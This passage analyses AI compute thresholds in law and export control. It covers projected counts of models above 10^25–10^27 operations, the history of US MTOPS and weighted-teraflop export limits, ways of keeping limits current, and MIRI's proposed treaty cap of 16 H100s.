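*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects how many models will exceed each threshold. It starts from an estimate of all the world's AI computing power and assigns 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides that share among models of different sizes. The largest model of each year gets between 5% and 50% of the total, and models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% between them. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals, from 1,000 runs with different assumptions.

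| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number above 10^25 grows about sevenfold in four years. More models cross each year than the year before, although the percentage growth slows.

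For the end of 2024, the median of 23 models is close to the 24 in Epoch AI's database. This match is limited evidence for the method, because the researchers set the size of the largest 2024 model to its recorded value. They also applied the method to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. But they had chosen most of the settings using data from 2017 to 2023, so this result shows that the method fits past data, not that it can predict future counts.

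Counts made after the forecast are a better test of it. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, on course for the projected 32 to 64 by the end of that year. Later counts are harder to make because leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and Ansari points out that no government can independently check what they report. The projections are more likely to be too low than too high because the database includes only notable models.

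In Scharre's figures, the computing used for the largest models doubled every seven months and spending on them every ten months, while GPU price-performance doubled every 2.1 years. At those rates, cheaper hardware accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth in computing, and rising budgets account for nearly all the rest. A threshold raised only in line with price-performance would therefore still cover more models every year.

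The projections count models, and one company can release several a year, so 165 models could come from a few dozen developers. The number of models matters more to a regulator who has to read a safety report on each one. The argument that thresholds will burden small companies depends more on the number of developers, which the study doesn't project.

### Scharre's projections against what happened

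Scharre expected the first model to reach 10^26 operations in early 2024, with a final training run costing about $155 million in 2022 dollars. He warned that the date would depend on the plans of a handful of companies. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach that level, about a year later, in February 2025. The largest 2024 model in Epoch AI's database was GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

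His projections for the most expensive run of each year were $280 million in 2024, $650 million in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026. The 2024 projection was far too high if GPT-4o was the largest model that year, because GPT-4o would have cost about $60 million at his own price of $155 million per 10^26 operations. The 2025 projection was closer. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost roughly half a billion dollars. Nobody outside the companies can say yet whether the 2026 projection was right.

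His projection for the price of a fixed 10^26 operations matters more for a threshold. With price-performance doubling every 2.1 years, that price falls from $155 million in 2024 to about $80 million in 2026 and $30 million in 2029. Data-centre chip prices allow a rough check. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 TPP, so enough chips to do 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation would cost about $370 million. Spread over three years of use, that is $30 million for the run, before servers, networking, electricity and the owner's profit, so a total near $80 million is plausible. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years instead, the 2029 price will be closer to $20 million.

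Scharre concluded that few organisations would be able to train a model at the threshold in the 2020s. His conclusion can fit with a projection of 81 models above 10^26 by 2028, because the same company can train several. A run costing tens of millions of dollars is beyond most start-ups and universities, but companies that spend hundreds of millions on their largest models can afford several such runs a year.

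New York's original law would have partly offset the fall in computing prices. According to FRB, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. On Scharre's path, the cost of a 10^26-operation run fell below $100 million around the middle of 2025. By January 2027, $100 million would buy about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have raised the effective threshold by 70% before the law applied. The amended law replaced the cost test with the revenue test, which protects small companies without exempting cheaper runs by large ones.

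### The case against compute thresholds

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold will quickly become obsolete. In her view, better data, better training methods and techniques that improve a model after training keep changing the relationship between compute and capability.

The evidence on algorithms supports her second point. Heim and Koessler themselves cite figures that support the first: improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With such gains, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, although the improvements usually add little to the operation count.

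Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy, but they think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They see a threshold as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model should then decide which safeguards it needs. They argue that training compute suits the first step because it has a combination of advantages that no other measure has. It is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can help verify it. Using less compute to stay under the threshold also generally makes the model weaker. Capability tests are more informative about risk, but they need a finished model and can't prove that an ability is absent.

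The laws mostly follow this approach. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify developers, then requires the large ones to assess whether their models have capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. It doesn't prescribe safeguards based on how many operations it took to train a model.

This answers Hooker's first point convincingly, because a filter can flag some harmless models without doing much harm. It answers her second less well. Nobody looks more closely at a model that the filter misses, so capability tests can't correct a threshold that has become too high. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in the law's findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

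How serious this is depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. If the aim is to catch new capabilities when they first appear, a fixed number keeps working, because the companies that spend the most tend to reach them first and their training runs only get larger. It will also cover more models than necessary, which mainly means extra paperwork. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as having this aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In 2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26. With Grok 4 at an estimated 5 × 10^26, the EU's threshold is now well below the frontier.

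If the aim is to watch everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous capability, a fixed threshold fails within a few years, and raising it makes matters worse. Scharre saw a reason to keep the threshold at 10^26 operations. He projected that the largest models would reach 10^28 by the late 2020s, and that better algorithms would then take about five years to reduce the compute needed for the same performance to 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would cover models that matched that performance with less compute for those five years, while one raised to 10^28 would miss them almost immediately.

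## How often limits are revised, and ways to keep them current

From the early 1990s until 2006, companies needed a US licence to export a computer to China or Russia if its speed exceeded a limit set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). US officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold in seven steps, then left it unchanged for four years. No other government limit on computing power has such a long history of revisions.

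### The limit in MTOPS

Most of these figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. The figures from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military buyers in those countries had a lower limit until 2000.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase | Time since previous change |
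|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× | about 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× | about 2 years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× | 41 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× | 12 months |
| 2006 | new measure | – | about 4 years |

Between January 1996 and July 1999, the limit grew at a rate that would double it every 4.2 years. From July 1999 to January 2002 it doubled every 7.6 months, and then it didn't grow. Between 1996 and 2006, it took a little over two years to double on average.

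That average is close to the rate at which ordinary computers got faster. A desktop with Intel's Pentium III processor did about 1,300 MTOPS in mid-1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. By 2004 most new desktops did between 6,000 and 12,000, so speed doubled every 1.6 to 2.3 years. Over ten years the limit rose about as fast as the hardware improved, but in most individual years it either did not change or rose much faster.

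The limit rose so fast after 1999 because officials were following servers, which contain several processors. Hoydysh (1999), testifying to Congress for a coalition of computer companies, projected that a server due in 2000 with eight Pentium III Xeon processors would reach 12,250 MTOPS, just under the new civilian limit of 12,300. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. The limit per processor had risen from about 1,540 to 5,940 MTOPS, a factor of 3.9. The remaining factor of four came from assuming that a widely sold server had 32 processors instead of eight.

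These jumps raised the limit so far that in 2004 it was still 16 to 32 times the speed of a new desktop. Sellers of personal computers therefore had little reason to complain when four years passed without a revision.

The margin doesn't measure what a computer at the limit could do for a weapons programme. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a frequently cited anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A computer of that speed was just as useful for designing aircraft in 2002, when officials allowed exports of computers almost 200 times as fast.

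### The Power Mac G4

In 1997 American computers turned up at Russian nuclear-weapons laboratories and at military sites in China. Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any government agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President had to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising the 2,000 MTOPS limit.

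Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, in the summer of 1999. Hoydysh, whose coalition included Apple, put the computer's 450 MHz processor at 2,775 MTOPS. Scaling by clock speed gives about 2,470 MTOPS for the 400 MHz version. IBM was selling a home computer with an AMD processor that also exceeded the limit, at 2,130 MTOPS.

Apple used the rule to advertise the Power Mac G4. Its television commercial told viewers that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* reports that tanks surrounded the computer on screen, and that Steve Jobs said at the launch that Apple was barred from exporting it to more than 50 countries.

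Both claims went too far. The G4 fell under the Commerce Department's rules for products with civilian and military uses, which are separate from the rules for weapons. Those rules did not ban civilian sales to Tier 3 countries, according to testimony at a 1999 House Armed Services Committee hearing on computer exports. A civilian customer in China could buy a G4 if no agency objected within ten days. In the first 13 months of the system, exporters gave notice of 938 computers, and the agencies let 828 go without a licence. They asked for licence applications for another 101 and approved 16 of those.

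Apple still had a problem, because a company that sells through shops can't easily notify the government of each customer and wait ten days. The law also required the Commerce Department to check every such computer after delivery. The department had checked only 104 of the 390 exported in fiscal year 1998, before home computers reached the limit. Sellers of gaming cards have a similar problem today with the notifications BIS requires for shipments to China.

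Most of the trouble came from the waiting period. President Clinton had announced on 1 July 1999, before Apple launched the G4, that he would raise the 2,000 limit to 6,500. The new limit would have been high enough for every G4 on sale, but Congress had until 23 January 2000 to review it. Hoydysh complained that computer companies typically had three-month product cycles, and that even a sale of tanks required only a 30-day review. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

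Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, made a serious case at the same hearing for keeping the limit and the wait. He said the notifications had worked, leading the government to block a $250,000 sale to India's Nuclear Power Corporation, whose reactors produced plutonium that India could use in weapons. He predicted that raising the limit to 6,500 would send at least 100 American computers to weapons sites. Even a widely sold computer could help such a site, so the two sides were partly talking about different things.

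### Reviews every six months

When Clinton raised the limits in July 1999, his administration promised to review them every six months. The Defense Department had refused to let the limits rise automatically with the technology, so officials had to decide on each increase. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the August 2000 increase into effect, repeated the promise and scheduled the next review for December.

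The schedule held for about 18 months. Increases followed in February 2000, August 2000 and January 2001, when the outgoing administration tripled the limit to 85,000. Wagner reports in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* that Clinton's officials would have preferred to drop most controls on computer hardware but left that decision to their successors. President Bush's administration raised the limit only once, a year later.

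The 1997 law required officials to justify each increase by assessing whether other countries could supply such computers, every militarily significant use for them, and the effect on national security. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found both of that year's justifications inadequate. They discussed only some of the military uses and left out clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. Clusters had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the new limit for a single computer was 28,000.

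The next increase GAO examined had a different problem, a forecast that proved too optimistic. The Bush administration had justified the limit of 190,000 by saying that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of them was making such a server in May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign supply because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally. The coalition for which Hoydysh had testified had requested the increase.

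A GAO director told the Senate in May 2000 that officials had previously relaxed controls on the basis of expected sales, and that they had used the term "widely available" to justify a change although nobody had defined it (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000).

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism but thought it missed the main issue, which was that a country could get around any limit by building clusters of computers. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast computer. The two departments therefore disagreed about whether the limit was still effective, while a third department was raising it.

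In 2002 officials revised the limit at least a year too early, although the usual worry about fixed limits is that they will be revised too slowly. A limit based on next year's products depends on forecasts, and the companies best placed to make those forecasts also want the limit to rise.

### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

By 2000 hardly anyone defended MTOPS as a measure, and those who did mainly argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none. GAO objected that MTOPS depended on a processor's clock rate and left out memory and the connections between processors. Critics now make similar complaints about TPP.

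In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance, which the United States adopted in 2006. The measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the peak rate of these operations by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

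The new limit followed a similar pattern to the old one. The Commerce Department set it at 0.75 WT in 2006 and did not raise it until 2011, when it went to 1.5. The limit rose to 8 in 2014 and 29 in 2018, and has since reached 70. It doubled every 2.4 years on average from 2006 to 2018, but every 1.7 years from 2011 to 2018.

Gaming cards score very low on this measure. The RTX 5090 does 64-bit operations at 1/64 of its FP32 speed, or about 1.6 trillion per second. Even with the higher weight, that is about 1.5 WT, a tiny fraction of the limit. Much of the speed that matters for AI also barely counts, because it comes from 16-bit and shorter formats. Regular revisions kept the limit current, but the measure no longer described the computers that officials had come to worry about, so in 2022 they had to write a separate rule for AI chips.

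### How far limits drift at today's intervals

This table shows the drift factor for the old computer limits and for current rules. The factor is 2^(T/D), where T is the time between revisions and D is the doubling time.

| Interval | Length (years) | Drift, slow estimate | Drift, fast estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS limit, average gap, 1999–2002 | 0.6 | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| MTOPS limit of 190,000, 2002–2006 | 4.3 | 3.7× | 6.4× |
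| US chip rules, October 2022 to October 2023 | 1.0 | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| US chip rules, October 2023 to January 2026 | 2.25 | 1.7× | 3.0× |
| US limit of 4,800 TPP, October 2022 to now | 4.2 | 2.6× | 7.7× |
| EU threshold of 10^25, August 2024 to now | 2.3 | 1.7× | 2.6× |

The slow and fast doubling times for MTOPS are the 2.3 and 1.6 years calculated for desktops. For the US chip rules, they are 3.1 years, based on gaming flagships since 2018, and 1.43 years, based on data-centre GPUs. The EU row uses price-performance, which doubled every 3.1 years for flagships at launch prices and every 1.7 years for data-centre chips.

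The US has changed its chip rules fairly often, but most of those changes did not change the limit of 4,800. That limit has now lasted about as long as the earlier limit of 190,000 MTOPS did. The earlier limit was at first far above the performance of any personal computer, while the best gaming card passed 4,800 in the same month that BIS introduced that limit.

So far, drift has been smaller than either estimate. The flagship gaming card has gained only 27% in TPP since October 2022, because NVIDIA has released just one new generation. Among data-centre GPUs, Rubin has about four times the TPP of the 2022 H100, according to NVIDIA's preliminary figures, while the fast estimate predicts 7.7 times. Over an interval with only one or two launches, the formula can easily be off by a factor of two.

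It also works in reverse. If officials can tolerate a drift of F, they need to revise the limit every

T = D × log2(F)

years. To keep drift below a factor of two, they would have to act every 3.1 years for gaming flagships and every 17 months for data-centre GPUs. Keeping it below 1.5 would take a revision every 22 months or every 10 months. The same formula tells them how much time a margin buys. A limit set at four times the best gaming card would last about six years.

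### Ways to keep a limit current

Punctual revisions don't settle which way a number should move. Suppose the EU had adopted an automatic rule in December 2023, when its threshold of 10^25 operations was about half of what it took to train GPT-4. These are the thresholds that four possible rules would give three years later:

| What the rule holds constant | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
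| The number itself | 10^25 |
| The hardware cost of reaching the threshold | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| The ratio to the largest training run | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| The performance of a model at the threshold | 5 × 10^23 |

The second row assumes that price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. The third uses the estimated 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, from July 2025, and larger runs since then would raise that row's result. The fourth assumes that better algorithms halve the computing a model needs every 8.4 months. The highest result is more than 450 times the lowest, so the choice of rule matters far more than whether the hardware estimate is fast or slow.

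**A fixed number** is the easiest limit to obey, since developers can plan years ahead, and it leaves no review for companies to lobby. It suits rule-makers who want the limit to cover more over time, such as officials who hope to widen the US lead in chips. In other cases, it gradually covers products and developers that nobody meant to cover. Setting the number high at the start delays this but leaves the limit too loose in its first years.

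**A scheduled review** makes officials reexamine the limit before complaints accumulate. The six-month reviews of 1999 show how quickly a schedule can lapse when it depends on one administration's promise. A review date set by statute is harder to skip, but officials may still make a bad decision.

**Delegating power to an agency** lets it change limits between reviews without new legislation. The EU lets its Commission change the 10^25 threshold this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that would allow faster changes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a technical body that would update the limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In an emergency, the body's director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. A conference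 would review the whole agreement every three years.

The US agencies of 2002 were fast enough, but they relied on an industry forecast, and an agency with sole access to the evidence could do the same today. An outside audit like GAO's helps only if someone acts on it, and the departments hadn't complied with similar recommendations in earlier GAO reports. An agency may also leave its delegated power unused, because it could be blamed if it raises a limit and something goes wrong.

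**A threshold tied to the largest training run**, such as one-tenth of the record, updates automatically and keeps a regulator's workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. But developers rarely publish their training compute, so the regulator may not know the record. One company's very large run would also raise the threshold for everyone else, so models that needed scrutiny last year would escape it this year even though their abilities hadn't changed.

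**A cost test** covers only runs above a certain price, as New York's original law did alongside its compute threshold. It automatically protects small developers as computing gets cheaper, but it needs an agreed way to price a run, which is hard when a company like Google designs its own chips and rents them to itself. Prices can also rise. In November 2026 a fixed budget bought less than a third as many RTX 5090s as at launch, so a cost test based on current prices would have covered much smaller runs, although the cards had not changed.

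**A product category**, such as chips "marketed for data centres", doesn't change as gaming cards improve and needs no forecast. But the seller decides how a chip is marketed, and the buyer can use it for something else. The computer controls had a similar problem because they set separate limits for civilian and military buyers. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers into a nuclear-weapons centre, and moving them took two years of negotiations. Officials abolished the civilian-military distinction in 2000, partly because it relied on a difference between four- and eight-processor machines, and that difference had disappeared.

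A category can also exempt too much. In 2000 the Senate was considering a bill that would have let any "mass-market" product be exported to almost every destination without a license. Under a rule like that, a chip would escape control by selling well. The current US rule avoids this by combining the category with a number in Note 2, but that number becomes outdated as chips improve.

Most of these methods either keep a limit fixed or raise it. But a limit meant to stop anyone from building a model with a particular ability has to fall as algorithms improve.

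### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also had two levels, one for a ban and one for regulation.

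The MIRI treaty also limits hardware, because an inspector can't see how many operations a hidden computer has done. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a total TPP of 253,184) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together over a network.

Dividing these limits by each card's specifications gives the number of gaming cards that would exceed them:

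| Card | Cards to exceed the TPP limit | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5080 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 3090 | 112 | 54 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 140 | 117 |

Either limit is enough, so the smaller number in each row applies. For the two oldest cards, that number comes from the memory limit, because they have a lot of memory relative to their speed.

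A gamer would not acquire 38 RTX 5090s by accident, since they would cost about $76,000 at the launch price or $250,000 at the November 2026 price and draw about 22 kilowatts. But a university laboratory or a small company could own that many, and volunteers could exceed the limit together. Training Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10^22 operations, using its developer's machines and those of roughly 60 volunteers at a time. Under the treaty, such a run would need approval, and the machines would probably count as one group.

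The limit is stricter for gaming cards than it looks, because TPP counts their faster mode. In the mode normally used for training, 38 RTX 5090s have half the rated speed of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running in FP8 at 50% utilisation would take a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. Under the same assumptions, the 38 gaming cards would take about two weeks and four years, even if their slower connections caused no delay.

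If flagship TPP keeps doubling every 3.1 years, a single gaming card will match the limit of 16 H100s around 2041 through hardware progress alone. Algorithmic progress is the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, and say the size of the chip groups that need monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. In November 2025, it took 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit. If the limit fell that fast, it would take 13 after one year, five after two years and two after three, and one would be enough in early 2029.

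To keep algorithms from improving, the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training and training over scattered machines. It would also restrict research into faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing can't last without it. If the restrictions worked, the hardware limit could stay near 16 H100s, though they consider one cut to eight possible. Eight H100s correspond to 19 RTX 5090s.

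Much therefore depends on whether governments could stop such research. The work needs far less equipment than training a large model, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Their proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to catch violations. They acknowledge that there is currently no political will for the treaty.

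Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A limit of one or two gaming cards would mean searching homes. The researchers doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and say it would be morally undesirable in any case.
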